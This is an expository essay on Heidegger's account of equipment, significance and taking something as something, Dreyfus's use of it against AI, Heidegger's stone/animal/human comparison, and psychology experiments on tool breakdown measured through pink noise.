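# Whether AI systems have a world of significance and intentionality

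## Heidegger's account of equipment, significance and taking something as something

Philosophers of artificial intelligence have long asked whether an artificial system can understand the things it deals with or only reacts to them. Suppose a robot arm grips a hammer and drives a nail into a board. The robot may take the hammer as a hammer, a thing for driving nails in the course of building something, or it may only produce the right movement when the right signals reach its motors. We can't tell which by watching the arm, because the nail goes in either way.

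Much of the debate goes back to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), whose main work, *Being and Time* (1927), describes at length how people deal with hammers, pens, doors and rooms in everyday life. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, based an argument about machines on this description.

Philosophers call the property of being about something, or directed at something, *intentionality*. Beliefs, fears and memories all have it, not just intentions to act. A road sign with a leaping deer is about deer, but only because road authorities and drivers use it that way. This is *derived* intentionality, which a thing gets from its users or interpreters. A driver's fear that a deer will run out is about deer whether or not anyone else interprets her. This is *original* intentionality, which a thing has in its own right. The sentences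 an AI system prints have at least derived intentionality, since people read them. The dispute is over whether anything in the system has original intentionality.

Two kinds of system come up most often. A *language model* is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It writes by adding one predicted piece after another. Engineers usually train it further to follow instructions. A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text and answers in text. In most designs, one part of the network converts the image into lists of numbers, which the rest processes alongside the words.

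### The hammer in use

Heidegger asked what it means for something to be, and he thought there are several ways of being. He reserved the word *Dasein*, ordinary German for "existence", for human beings, as the ones who understand being. The word "intentionality" hardly occurs in *Being and Time*, but in lectures of the same year he set out to interpret intentionality more radically than his predecessors had.

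In *Being and Time*, Heidegger starts from what people do most of the time, which is handling and using things. Someone who wants to go through a door uses the latch without first studying it. He warns against calling what we meet in this way "things", because the word already implies substance, matter and extension. He also rejects the usual solution of calling them things with a value attached, complaining that nobody has explained what this attachment consists in.

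Heidegger calls the things we use *equipment*. A piece of equipment is always for doing something, and it depends on other equipment. A pen, for example, depends on ink, paper, a blotting pad, a table and a lamp. So strictly speaking there is no such thing as *an* equipment. Someone who walks into a study first encounters the room as a place to live and work in, and only then the individual items in it.

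A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the wall going up and hardly at all to the hammer. Heidegger says a tool has to withdraw in this way to be properly what it is. He calls this *readiness-to-hand*, and insists that however sharply we look at the outward appearance of a thing, "we cannot discover anything ready-to-hand". Using a tool still involves its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection. Mark Wrathall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, describes this as constantly monitoring the whole context of action. In his example, a writer with a fountain pen is also attuned to the paper, and through it to the desk and chair, and adjusts her posture to suit them all.

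These references extend beyond the workshop to nature and other people. A shoe refers to leather, the leather to hides, and the hides to animals that somebody raised. In another of Heidegger's examples, the roof over a railway platform is built to allow for bad weather. The shoe also refers to the person who will wear it or, if it is mass-produced, to an average wearer. Other people are therefore present in the workshop even when the carpenter is alone there.

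### From the hammer to a way of living

In section 18 Heidegger follows one chain of references to its end. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, fastening is for protection against bad weather, and that protection is for the sake of giving people shelter. He calls each link an "involvement". Wrathall prefers to translate the German word as *affordance*, a term from psychology for an action that the surroundings make possible for a creature with a given body and skills.

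The chain ends at the shelter. A house is for living in, and living is not equipment with a further use. It belongs to a being whose own existence is an issue for it, who has to be somebody or other and can do so well or badly. Heidegger calls the end of the chain a *for-the-sake-of-which*. In *Some Terminology in Being and Time*, a Georgetown University glossary for students, William Blattner warns against understanding this as a goal. His examples are being a student, being a mother, and being the black sheep in the family. Unlike building a shed, being a carpenter is not a task that someone can finish.

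Followed in reverse, the chain explains why anything in the workshop has a point. A sound roof matters because someone lives as, say, a parent. Because the roof matters, the beams must hold, so there is a use for nails and therefore for the hammer. Heidegger calls the whole set of these relations *significance*. The *world*, in his sense, is what they hold together. Blattner describes the world as the tools, tasks, roles and ways of living, and significance as the webbing between them.

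World in this sense differs from the physical universe. In a passage of his commentary reprinted in *from hubert dreyfus being in world 31* (2016), Dreyfus points out that people speak of the sins of the world but never of the sins of the universe. The business world and the world of mathematics are local versions of the shared world. All of them are public, and on Dreyfus's reading nobody has a private world that is intelligible by itself and more basic than the shared one.

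Heidegger holds that the totality of involvements in a workshop is "earlier" than any single item of equipment. If he is right, a record in the robot's memory that hammers are for driving nails would give it one relation without the whole that makes that relation intelligible. (Which of its many relations a system should attend to at a given moment is a further difficulty, known as the frame problem.) Heidegger also holds that the carpenter can be familiar with her world without its relations being clear to her in theory, so she need not be able to state them. A machine's ability or inability to describe such a web of relations therefore would not show whether it had one.

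*Care* is Heidegger's name for the structure by which a being's own existence is at issue for it, so that things can matter to it. It does not mean tenderness or worry. Care includes dealing with things, such as using a hammer, which he calls concern, and dealing with other people, which he calls solicitude. Moods are also part of care, since they reveal how things matter. A carpenter who fears a coming storm sees an open roof as a danger and a tarpaulin as protection.

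Heidegger's evidence that all dealings with things rest on care comes partly from anxiety. On Wrathall's account, an anxious person still sees possibilities for action, but they no longer matter to her, and she notices what had been holding her everyday activity together. This evidence is hard to check because commentators disagree about which experience Heidegger is describing. Wrathall reports that one identifies it with the effects of emotional trauma, that Blattner identifies its core with what we now call depression, and that a third finds several different experiences under the one name.

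It is also unclear whether the account applies only to human beings. Heidegger defines Dasein by its way of being, not its biology, and Wrathall notes that Heidegger leaves open whether there are non-human beings of the same kind. The philosopher John Haugeland went further and read "Dasein" as covering any coherent pattern that people generate and maintain by conforming to one another, including science and language. Wrathall thinks the textual support for this reading is equivocal at best, since Heidegger also says outright that each of us is a Dasein.

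### When the hammer fails

Tools do not always withdraw. Section 16 deals with equipment that is *unready-to-hand*, and Heidegger distinguishes three cases:

- The hammer is damaged, or the wrong size for the job. It becomes *conspicuous*.
- Something is missing. If the nails have run out, the hammer and boards that are still there become *obtrusive*: they lie about, and the carpenter stands helplessly in front of them.
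- Something is in the way, like a stack of timber that has to be moved before work can start. It is *obstinate*.

In each case the carpenter discovers that the hammer is unusable by working, not by looking it over and listing its properties. When the link between the hammer and its task breaks, she notices that link explicitly for the first time, along with what the hammer was for and everything connected with the job. Heidegger says the workshop lights up as something she had in view all along without attending to it. He needs breakdowns because the world stays inconspicuous whenever things go well, and would otherwise be very hard to bring into view.

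A thing is *present-at-hand* when someone observes it as an object with properties, such as a steel head of a certain mass on an ash handle of a certain length. Breakdown only partly reveals a thing this way. A damaged hammer briefly shows its bare physical side, but the carpenter still regards it as something to repair or shove aside, so it remains equipment. The translators of the standard English edition note that only the case of the missing item reveals things as just present-at-hand. Outside breakdown, seeing a thing as present-at-hand takes a deliberate change of attitude. Heidegger contrasts the botanist's plants with the flowers of the hedgerow, and the source of a river as a geographer maps it with the spring in the valley.

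(Some translations call the ready-to-hand "available" and the present-at-hand "occurrent". The distinction is the same.)

### Why use comes before observation

The natural objection is that Heidegger has the order backwards, and that people first perceive an object with a shape and a weight and then think of it as good for hammering. On this view, readiness-to-hand is something the mind adds to neutral matter.

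Heidegger replies that this gets the order of discovery wrong. If the colouring story were true, people would first come across things as purely present-at-hand, and in everyday life they do not. People achieve bare observation by holding back from what they were doing. Wrathall adds that equipment and physical objects do not divide up in the same way, so there need not be one object to be coloured for each possibility of action. Heidegger also explains why the colouring story seems so obvious. Anyone who stops to reflect on the hammer has already stepped back from using it, so she finds an object with properties and supposes that she had been dealing with that object from the start.

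Heidegger also considers the objection that the ready-to-hand must be founded on the present-at-hand, because there would be no hammers without wood and steel. He grants the premise for the sake of argument but questions whether the conclusion follows. The fact that a hammer depends physically on its materials does not show that people understand it by way of them.

This argument rests on a description of experience, which readers have to test against their own. The description seems to hold up well for familiar tools. It is less obvious for an unfamiliar kitchen gadget, which people inspect before they have any idea what it is for, though Heidegger could answer that they inspect it as some piece of kitchen equipment. Either way, the argument is about the order in which things make sense to people, and it leaves open what happens first in the eye and the brain. An engineer can accept it and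 still build a robot that computes a hammer's shape first and its use afterwards. Concluding that such a robot fails to take the hammer as a hammer requires the further premise that understanding has to arise in the human order, and Heidegger does not argue for that premise in sections 15 and 16.

### The as-structure

The phrase "taking something as something" comes from sections 31 to 33, in the chapter *Being-in as Such*. For Heidegger, understanding is first of all an ability. He builds on a German expression, close to the English "being on top of something", that links understanding with being able to manage. To understand is to see what is possible. Wrathall illustrates this with chess. A beginner understands a pawn when she knows which moves are open to it, and a stronger player sees in the same pawn a capture that would weaken her own position.

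*Interpretation* is the working-out of such an understanding. When the carpenter sorts, repairs or adjusts her tools, they take on the structure of something as something. If she asks what one of them is, the answer is what it is for. Heidegger holds that people see what is around them as a table, a door, a carriage or a bridge before they make any statement about it. The door already has its place in a web of uses, and interpretation makes that place explicit. People do not first see a bare object and then, in his phrase, "throw a 'signification'" over it. Seeing something without any "as" is possible but takes an effort of readjustment, and he says that when we merely stare at something, we have stopped understanding it.

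Heidegger also names three conditions that must be in place before interpretation, which Blattner's glossary helps explain. *Fore-having* is the background a person brings along, here a familiarity with workshops. *Fore-sight* is the angle from which she approaches the item, such as the part it might play in the job. *Fore-conception* is the set of concepts in which she spells out the result. Understanding is therefore circular, since a person must already understand a good deal to interpret anything. Heidegger thinks this circle is unavoidable, and harmless if entered in the right way.

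Heidegger gives a more compact version of this account in his lectures on logic. In the section *The basic structure of λόγος* (Greek for speech or reason), he describes a person as always living ahead in what a thing is for and coming back from there to the thing in front of her. The "as" in taking something as something expresses this movement. The carpenter is already concerned with the finished wall and understands the hammer in terms of it.

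In section 33 Heidegger treats assertion as a derivative form of interpretation. A carpenter who puts down a hammer because it is too heavy and reaches for a lighter one has already interpreted it as too heavy, and the sentence "this hammer is too heavy" puts that earlier "as" into words. If a vision-language model is given a photograph of a hammer and answers "a hammer", then on Heidegger's account the correct answer does not by itself show whether there was a prior interpretation for the model to put into words.

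### Where stimulus and response come in

The main distinctions in *Being and Time* are between the ready-to-hand and the present-at-hand, and between both of these and Dasein. The book mainly argues against Descartes' picture of a mind without a body facing a world of extended matter, and against a philosophical tradition that treats looking as the basic way to access things. Writers on AI often present Heidegger as contrasting taking something as something with merely responding to a stimulus, but the book is not organised around that contrast.

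The contrast with stimulus and response comes largely from Dreyfus, who drew it when applying Heidegger to machines. An earlier entry on Heidegger in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) names Dreyfus and the philosopher Michael Wheeler as examples of Heidegger's influence on cognitive science. Dreyfus argues that a computer produces outputs from inputs that mean nothing to it, whereas a skilled person responds to a situation that already matters to her and draws her to act. He calls this pull a *solicitation*. But he also says, in a remark that Wrathall quotes, that a person going out through a door does not, at her best, experience the door as a door, or experience it at all; there is only the pull to go out. If that describes human skill correctly, then the phrase "taking something as something" cannot distinguish the carpenter from the robot without further explanation.

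## What separates using a thing from responding to a stimulus

A person walks out through a door while thinking about lunch, and a delivery robot rolls out behind her. Dreyfus's case for treating the two differently, like Heidegger's account of the hammer, rests on a description of what it is like to use things. We need to know what such a description could establish before we ask whether it is right.

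### What a description of experience can establish

People's descriptions of their experience are evidence about them, but descriptions of skilled use are unusually hard to check. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (Dreyfus, 2007) points out that watching yourself hammer makes you hammer worse. So nobody can inspect absorbed use without disturbing it, and people have to rely on what they remember afterwards. A report like "I didn't notice the door" is weak evidence because the person may not have taken the door as anything, or may have taken it as the way out without dwelling on it.

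Dreyfus accepts that such descriptions can be corrected. He relies heavily on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described skilled action as a movement towards equilibrium, a state in which a person has the best possible grip on her situation. Dreyfus compares this with a model of the brain by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who worked with rabbits. In the model, the brain keeps moving from one state to the next without coming to rest, and Dreyfus concludes that talk of reaching equilibrium is misleading. But when Freeman brings "expectations" into his account of the brain, Dreyfus suspects him of doing phenomenology (the study of experience by describing it) badly. Dreyfus therefore uses the brain model to correct a description of experience in one place and a description to question the brain model in another, but gives no rule for deciding which should take priority.

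Dreyfus gives phenomenologists the job of clarifying what a theory has to explain. If people respond to the significance of a situation, a theory of human skill must explain how they do it, and a program that reacts only to preset features doesn't. This would make the program inadequate as a model of people, but a further premise is needed to show that it doesn't understand doors in some way of its own.

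There are two ways to get that further conclusion. One is to hold that, by the meaning of "use", nothing counts as using a door unless it has the features of human use. Anyone who thinks there could be other kinds of understanding will reject this. The other is to predict that a system without those features will eventually fail at ordinary tasks, which engineers can test. Dreyfus notes that Michael Wheeler, a philosopher sympathetic to Heidegger, praised him for making the dispute empirical. If such a system succeeded, the prediction would be false, but the description of human experience might still be accurate.

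### Does a person leaving a room take the door as a door?

In section 32 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger says that when we use things, even plainly seeing them already involves taking them as something. Dreyfus thinks absorbed use has no such as-structure. He cites Heidegger's 1925–26 lectures on logic, where Heidegger says that what is first given to us is the "for writing", the "for going in and out", the "for sitting". Dreyfus takes this literally and concludes that a person going out doesn't experience the door as a door, but simply presses into the possibility of going out. On his view, an onlooker can still correctly describe her as using the door as a door, but she perceives it as one only if she steps back from what she is doing.

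Dreyfus had earlier thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, namely equipment. He later came to think that a hammer lying in a drawer isn't ready-to-hand, and that Heidegger at his best would agree. He admits that Heidegger is unclear about this and often writes of lamps, tables and doors as having their place among other equipment.

Heidegger also says in the logic lectures that when we see a board, a bench or a policeman straight away, we always take it *as* something, although the "as" does not become explicit. This is consistent with the passage Dreyfus relies on if an act can have a structure that the person never notices. The person understands the door in terms of going out, which is all the "as" means at this stage, but she doesn't experience a door with a purpose attached. Dreyfus infers from the missing experience that the structure is missing too, an inference Heidegger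 had warned against.

One of Dreyfus's own examples also counts against him here. People often feel no pull towards a better grip on their situation, and he suggests that Merleau-Ponty would explain this by comparing it to an airport radio beacon that signals only when a plane strays off course. The beacon is still guiding the plane while it is silent. If a pull can guide someone without her feeling it, an "as" could guide her without her noticing it.

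So Dreyfus is probably wrong about Heidegger's text, but he may still be right about how people use doors. Suppose the handle comes off in the person's hand, and she immediately heads for another exit. This suggests she had understood all along what the door was for. Dreyfus could reply that she was drawn to go out the whole time, and that the other exit now solicits her instead. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this, because it interrupts the activity they disagree about.

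On Dreyfus's reading, a vision-language model that labels a door "door" has shown nothing about absorbed use, which is the basic case, because labelling happens when someone has stepped back from that use. A robot therefore doesn't need a label for doors to use them in this way. Heidegger's text suggests a similar view of labels, since it treats assertions as derivative. But the two readings differ over what to look for instead. On Heidegger's, the system would deal with the door in terms of what the door is for. On Dreyfus's, the situation has to draw the system into a flexible response, and the system has to experience that response as making things better or worse. We can test a robot for flexibility, but it is much less clear how to test whether it has that experience.

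### The stone, the lizard and the bee

Heidegger later used the "as" to separate people from animals. His 1929–30 lectures, translated as *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics* (Heidegger, 1995), compare three theses: the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and man is world-forming.

A stone on a path presses on the earth but has no access to anything around it. If someone throws it into a ditch, it stays there. A lizard basking on a warm rock has sought the rock out, and if someone moves the lizard away, it looks for the rock again. So the lizard has some access to the rock. But it can't take the rock *as* a rock, so Heidegger suggests crossing out the word "rock" when we say that the lizard is lying on one. Similarly, a blade of grass is only a "beetle-path" to the beetle that climbs it.

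Heidegger provisionally defines world as whatever a being has access to and can deal with. A lizard would have a world by that definition, so he adds that world requires access to things *as* the things they are. An animal is open to its surroundings but has no world in this sense, a condition he calls poverty. He denies that this is a ranking, and says that an amoeba is just as complete as an elephant.

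Heidegger's main evidence comes from bees. Experimenters placed a bee in front of a bowl holding more honey than it could drink. It drank for a while, then stopped and flew off. But when they cut away a bee's abdomen while it was drinking, it kept drinking as the honey ran out behind it. Heidegger concludes that the bee recognises neither the surplus of honey nor the loss of its abdomen. Satiation normally stops the bee drinking by inhibiting that drive and letting another, the drive to fly home, take over.

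He also describes experiments on how bees find their way back to the hive. An experimenter catches a bee that has just reached its feeding place and keeps it in a dark box for a few hours while the sun moves. When released, the bee flies off in the wrong direction, and the error matches the change in the sun's position. It flies about the distance to the hive, then stops and searches. In a familiar landscape with trees and houses, bees use those as landmarks instead.

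Heidegger calls what the bee does *behaviour*, and reserves *comportment* for how humans relate to things. Behaviour is more than a sequence of events, since a worm flees from a mole in a sense that a leaf blown by the wind does not. But behaviour is driven, and the animal is so taken up by whatever releases its drives that it can't stand back and apprehend that thing as something. He calls this condition *captivation*.

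On Heidegger's account, even a bee does more than respond mechanically, which complicates the contrast between use and response. Something can act as a stimulus for an animal only because the animal's drives already make it open to things of that kind. He describes a ring around each animal that determines what can affect it. So he distinguishes three cases where the usual contrast has two: the sun warms a stone, the scent of clover draws a bee, and a carpenter picks up a hammer.

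The bee experiment shows that the amount of honey left in the bowl doesn't stop the bee drinking, but it doesn't show how the bee encounters the honey while it drinks. A person who never felt full might also go on eating, and we wouldn't conclude that she failed to recognise bread as bread. Heidegger's reading also partly assumes what the experiment was supposed to support. He asks whether the bee's staying at a flower proves that it recognises honey there, and answers no, "especially if we can and indeed must" interpret its activity as driven.

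### Tools, organs and where a machine would fall

Heidegger had another reason for distinguishing animals from machines. Biologists of his time often described organs as instruments, which he argued was a mistake. A pen is *ready* for writing, but it has no capacity to write. It is a finished thing that anyone can pick up, and it has no urge to write. An eye can't be put down for someone else to use. Strictly speaking, the organism has the capacity to see, not the eye, which grows out of that capacity and serves it.

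His clearest example is single-celled animals. In some of them, an opening forms around a piece of food and becomes a mouth, then a stomach, then an intestine, then an anal tract. These organs come and go in a fixed order, so the capacity to feed must exist before any of them. He argues that an animal has eyes because it can see, not the other way round.

Heidegger describes a machine as equipment that runs on its own and whose purpose determines how its parts fit together. Someone has to build, operate and repair it, while an organism produces, regulates and renews itself within limits. He warns against stopping at this contrast, because people who do tend to credit the organism with a hidden vital force. So on his view, giving a robot the ability to repair itself wouldn't be enough to make it an organism. We would still have to ask whether its parts served a capacity of its own.

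This puts machines in an odd position. Equipment, he says, is presumably worldless and yet *belongs* to world, because it is what it is only through human activity. Machines therefore differ both from a stone, which is simply worldless, and from an animal, which is poor in world. A computer would then have a place in the carpenter's world, as her hammer does, without having a world itself. Derived intentionality depends on people in much the same way.

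Heidegger was thinking of typewriters, motorbikes and aeroplanes, and parts of his account have dated. He says that a machine can't stop or change its operation by itself, but a thermostat does. He also says that the construction plan already lays out how the components will work together. Engineers choose a neural network's general design and training task, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical values. His claim that people give machines their purposes has held up better. Anyone who wants to class a trained system with animals would have to show that it has drives or needs of its own, and learning alone doesn't show that.

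Other writers have used the comparison differently. Kimijima (君嶋), in *AI やロボット工学に寄与するかもしれないハイデガーの洞察* ("Insights from Heidegger that might contribute to AI and robotics"), examines three models of intelligence in historical order: traditional symbolic AI, the "Cambrian" intelligence of Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots, and a "Neolithic" intelligence named after a suggestion by Anderson. Across all three, Kimijima asks what humans share with animals and how they differ. Kimijima thus applies the comparison to particular designs, whereas Heidegger's remark concerns machines in general. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) follows Haugeland, who wrote that computers "don't give a damn", and holds that software treats the world as a meaningless collection of data points, which would put a computer closer to the stone than to the lizard.

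### Whether people and animals share a kind of significance

Dreyfus draws the line differently. He thinks people and animals share a basic way of coping and a kind of significance that goes with it, in which an organism experiences its surroundings in terms of what it needs to find its way about. People also have a second kind of significance, which comes from the stand they take on their own lives. Dreyfus says that by the time of *Being and Time* Heidegger was interested only in this second kind. Dreyfus sets it aside to concentrate on what people share with animals.

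Dreyfus's description of the door closely matches Heidegger's description of the bee. The person leaving the room feels a pull to go out without experiencing the door, much as the bee follows a drive to drink without apprehending the honey. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger even described people absorbed in their everyday dealings as *benommen*, the German word he later used for captivated animals. So if Dreyfus is right about the door, the "as" can't be what separates human use from animal behaviour in the ordinary case. At most, it separates people from animals when people step back from what they are doing.

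By Heidegger's standard, a machine would have to take things as something, which he thinks no animal does. Dreyfus would count something more like an animal's responsiveness as a real achievement, but he denies that the robots of his time had it. He compares Brooks's robots to ants because the robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. The comparison is slightly awkward for him, because if animals in general find significance in what they encounter, ants presumably do too, and then the robots are less like ants than he suggests.

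Many readers think Heidegger underrated animals. Jacques Derrida, probably the best known of these critics, objected among other things to talk of "the animal" in the singular, as though one account could fit every species. Heidegger's choice of examples partly supports the complaint. He says he will start with behaviour remote from that of the higher animals, which seems so close to our own, and so he picks bees. He then applies the result to animals as such, though we can learn very little about a dog from a bee that goes on drinking.

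Heidegger considers some awkward cases, such as animals that build nests, rear their young and play, but he tends to fit them to his account instead of using them to test it. Many female insects, for example, devour the male after mating. This might be a primitive sort of taking-as, in which the female takes the male first as a mate and then as prey. Heidegger sees it only as one drive giving way to another, and says that the male is never there for the female simply as a living creature. He doesn't say what an animal would have to do to prove him wrong.

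He also raises an objection to his own thesis that animals are poor in world. Being deprived of something seems to require knowing something of it, and he has denied that animals know anything of world. Perhaps, then, animals are poor in world only in comparison with us. He takes the objection seriously enough to consider dropping the thesis, but in the end he keeps it as an unresolved problem.

### Five differences between use and bare response

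Neither Heidegger nor Dreyfus gives a list of what use has and bare response lacks. The following one is a reconstruction from their descriptions.

1. **Use follows what a thing is for.** A bare response follows a fixed feature, such as a colour or a temperature, even when that feature no longer has anything to do with the purpose.
2. **Use depends on other things and on the task.** The same hammer calls for a different action when the nails have run out, or when the job is to take a wall down.
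3. **Use can go wrong by the agent's own standard.** A response can also disappoint someone else, such as the designer, but that is a different matter.
4. **Breakdown changes how the agent meets the thing.** The hammer that had withdrawn from attention becomes conspicuous, a change that psychologists have tried to detect in the laboratory.
5. **Use serves something the agent cares about.** The chain of purposes ends in a life that the agent is trying to lead.

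Dreyfus would accept that use follows what a thing is for, but only if this doesn't mean that the carpenter experiences an object with a function. Heidegger would probably object to separating the five at all, since he thinks a thing has a purpose only within a whole that someone cares about. Separating them is still useful, because a system may have some and not others.

| | Thermostat | Bee | Carpenter |
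|---|---|---|---|
| What the thing is for | No. A hot lamp near the sensor makes it turn off the heating in a cold room. | Partly. It follows a misleading angle to the sun, but then searches for the hive. | Yes. Without a hammer she may use a mallet. |
| Other things and the task | Barely. It reacts to the reading and the setting, whether or not anyone is home. | Partly. Satiation turns it from drinking to flying home. | Yes. She chooses the hammer to suit the nails, the boards and the job. |
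| Its own standard | No. The owner decides what counts as too cold. | Disputed. It searches on missing the hive, but drinks on without an abdomen. | Yes. She sees that the nail is bent and pulls it out. |
| Breakdown | No. With a faulty sensor it goes on switching as before. | Disputed. It changes what it does, but perhaps only because another drive takes over. | Yes. She notices the loose hammer head and what it is holding up. |
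| Something it cares about | No, on either Heidegger's or Dreyfus's account. | Needs, certainly. Care in Heidegger's sense, no. | Yes. She is making a home, or a living. |

Bees are the hard case for this distinction. When bees return to a place from which a beekeeper has moved the hive a few metres, they fly to the empty spot and then search until they find the hive. Heidegger says that they become "suspicious" there, which is surprising because he holds that animals can't take anything as missing. He explains the search as one drive redirecting another. Someone closer to Dreyfus could say that the empty spot matters to the bee because it needs the hive. The observed flight path is consistent with both explanations.

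An engineer can improve the thermostat. A second sensor would keep the lamp from causing false readings, a contact on the window could pause the heating while someone airs the room, and a fault detector could switch the device to a backup mode. The thermostat would then serve its purpose better, respond to more of its surroundings and react differently to a breakdown. These are matters of degree, and we can test for them in any machine by changing its surroundings and observing what it does. The test wouldn't show whether the thermostat had also come to encounter its sensor differently, as the carpenter does her hammer, or had only acquired another response. The improvements also wouldn't give it a standard of its own, since the owner still sets the temperature. Whether anything could matter to a machine is a separate question that doesn't depend on how many sensors it has.

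## Experiments on people whose tools stop working

Heidegger says that a tool goes unnoticed while it works and draws attention when it fails. If he is right, the change should affect how people move and what else they can do at the same time. Psychologists can measure both without relying on anyone's memory of being absorbed in a task. But Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, report finding no laboratory work on Heidegger when they searched a large database of psychology articles in December 2009. They saw this as a gap in the debate about AI too, because Dreyfus's case against early AI relies on Heidegger's description and not all readers recognise their own experience in it.

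### Herding a dot with a faulty mouse

Participants played a simple computer game in which they moved a green dot with a mouse. A blue dot moved away from the green one, and participants had to keep the blue dot close to the centre of the screen, roughly as a dog herds a sheep. The program also gave the blue dot small random movements, so nobody could hold it still and rest. While playing, participants counted backwards by threes out loud.

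Each trial lasted 60 seconds. About halfway through, the program disturbed the link between the mouse and the green dot, so that the dot jumped around its correct position but still roughly followed the mouse. The researchers had adjusted the disturbance in pilot trials to make the game hard but not impossible, because they wanted the mouse to become unready-to-hand, meaning awkward but still in use. They expected that the mouse would have become present-at-hand if the pointer had stopped responding altogether.

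The first experiment recorded the hand movements of six students, who each did six trials with a three-second disturbance. In the second experiment, each participant did one trial with a six-second disturbance, and the researchers counted how many numbers the participant said in each six-second block. The researchers analysed nine participants after excluding four others. Two had let the blue dot escape, and two had stopped counting during the disturbance and never resumed.

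The second experiment was based on the idea that attention is limited, so a person who has to attend to the mouse has less attention left for arithmetic. Counting slowed during the disturbance and afterwards returned to about its earlier rate. In *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, a later paper on the same data, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011) describe the average count in the disturbed block as close to zero.

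### How detrended fluctuation analysis works

The researchers predicted that a person and a working mouse would act as a single system, and that this would be visible in small irregularities in the hand's motion. They studied these irregularities, rather than where the hand went or how well people played, using *detrended fluctuation analysis*, which measures whether irregularities at one moment are related to irregularities much later.

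They started with the hand's side-to-side acceleration, since a person has to apply force to change how the mouse is moving. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Replace each value in the series with the running total up to that point.
2. Cut the running total into windows of *n* readings and fit a straight line to each window.
3. Subtract the line, which removes the trend. Square what is left, average the squares and take the square root. The result, *F*(*n*), is the typical size of the leftover fluctuation.
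4. Repeat this for other values of *n*.
5. Plot the logarithm of *F*(*n*) against the logarithm of *n*. If the points lie close to a straight line, *F*(*n*) is proportional to *n* raised to the power α, and α is the slope of the line.

Movements can drift further in a longer window, so *F*(*n*) always grows with *n*, and α measures how fast. If each irregularity is independent of the ones before, as in a series of coin tosses, windows four times as long have fluctuations only twice as large, and α is 0.5. Engineers call this *white noise*. If α is close to 1, windows four times as long have fluctuations about four times as large, because a deviation goes on influencing later movements for a long time. This is called *pink noise*, or 1/f noise.

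Dotov and his co-authors calculated α for successive five-second stretches of each trial. It was above 0.5 while the mouse worked, fell during the disturbance and recovered afterwards. Even during the disturbance, α stayed above 0.5 by a small but statistically significant margin, so they did not find the complete change to white noise they had hoped for.

Dotov and colleagues argue that an incomplete drop fits Heidegger, because unreadiness-to-hand is a deficient form of readiness-to-hand and not its opposite. This seems a little convenient, since they would presumably have counted a complete drop as support too. The drop may also have been incomplete simply because a five-second stretch that contains a three-second disturbance also contains at least two seconds with a normal mouse, which would pull α back up.

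I would be more worried about what caused the drop.

The program made the pointer jump at random, and people trying to correct for random jumps will make more random movements. The jumps alone would therefore cause some loss of correlation, however the participants related to the mouse.

### Where the attention goes

Slower counting shows that the game took up more of people's capacity, but not that they were attending to the mouse. They may have been concentrating harder on the blue dot. The 2010 paper acknowledges that it tracks attention only indirectly. It describes the two participants who stopped counting as having shifted their attention to the herding task, whereas on Heidegger's account it should shift to the tool. A better test would directly compare attention to the tool with attention to the task. Alzayat, Hancock and Nacenta proposed a framework for doing this with touchscreens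 and similar devices in *Measuring Readiness-to-Hand through Differences in Attention to the Task*.

Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) followed up with a stronger disturbance in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*. They again had people steer erratically moving objects while doing a second task. During the disturbance, people steered worse, as expected, but remembered task-irrelevant features better. A second experiment replicated both results. Physiological measurements showed that the change didn't necessarily come with a stress response, so it is probably not just a side effect of stress.

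This result fits with the slower counting if breakdown changes what people attend to as well as using up attention. If a faulty mouse only used up attention, people should remember less about everything else. A person steering smoothly has no use for irrelevant features and ignores them. When steering fails, she looks more widely at what is in front of her, which also leaves less capacity for arithmetic. Heidegger's account predicts something like this, since he thinks people notice things as objects with properties when their work is interrupted. The ordinary idea that people look around for clues when something goes wrong predicts it too.

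The two papers also describe the result of breakdown differently. The earlier one says that the mouse became unready-to-hand, and the later one says present-at-hand. The stronger disturbance partly justifies the change, but for Heidegger even a damaged hammer is still equipment. Better recall of irrelevant features doesn't show whether the participants had stopped taking the mouse as a mouse.

### Does pink noise show that person and tool are one system?

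The argument from pink noise to a single system goes back to work such as *Self-Organization of Cognitive Performance*, by Van Orden, Holden and Turvey, which found pink noise in people's reaction times and in how quickly they named words. The argument relies on distinguishing *component-dominant* systems, in which each part has a fixed job and the behaviour is the sum of what the parts do, from *interaction-dominant* systems, in which the parts constantly change one another's behaviour. In an interaction-dominant system, a small fluctuation in one part spreads through the others and comes back, which gives the system a long memory that appears as pink noise.

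Chemero's *Dynamics, Data, and Noise in the Cognitive Sciences* illustrates the difference with a computer program that controls a robotic arm. If noise in the commands makes the arm miss a weld by a few millimetres, the miss does not affect the next weld. The program and arm are component-dominant, and their errors are not correlated over long periods.

Critics reply that other systems can also produce pink noise. Chemero cites simulations by Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff in which component-dominant systems do so. He grants that the inference is "not foolproof", but objects that these simulated systems were contrived to give the result and that no principle of physiology or psychology supports them. He even calls interaction-dominance the only explanation available, which is a strong claim because pink noise can arise in several known ways. His 2011 paper with Nie and Dotov is more cautious.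 It concedes that pink noise is not sufficient to show interaction-dominance, and adds that the weight of a limb produces correlations over short intervals, which may account for part of the pattern.

Nie and colleagues therefore reanalysed the hand movements with a method that allows small and large fluctuations to have different exponents. A wide spread of exponents, called *multifractality*, is supposed to be better evidence of interaction-dominance. The average spread was 0.236 before the disturbance, 0.202 in the section containing it and 0.199 afterwards. They had predicted that it would narrow, but not that it would fail to recover. They suggest that the disturbance had worn people out. But α and the counting rate did recover, so the mouse was ready-to-hand again by those measures, though not by the supposedly better one.

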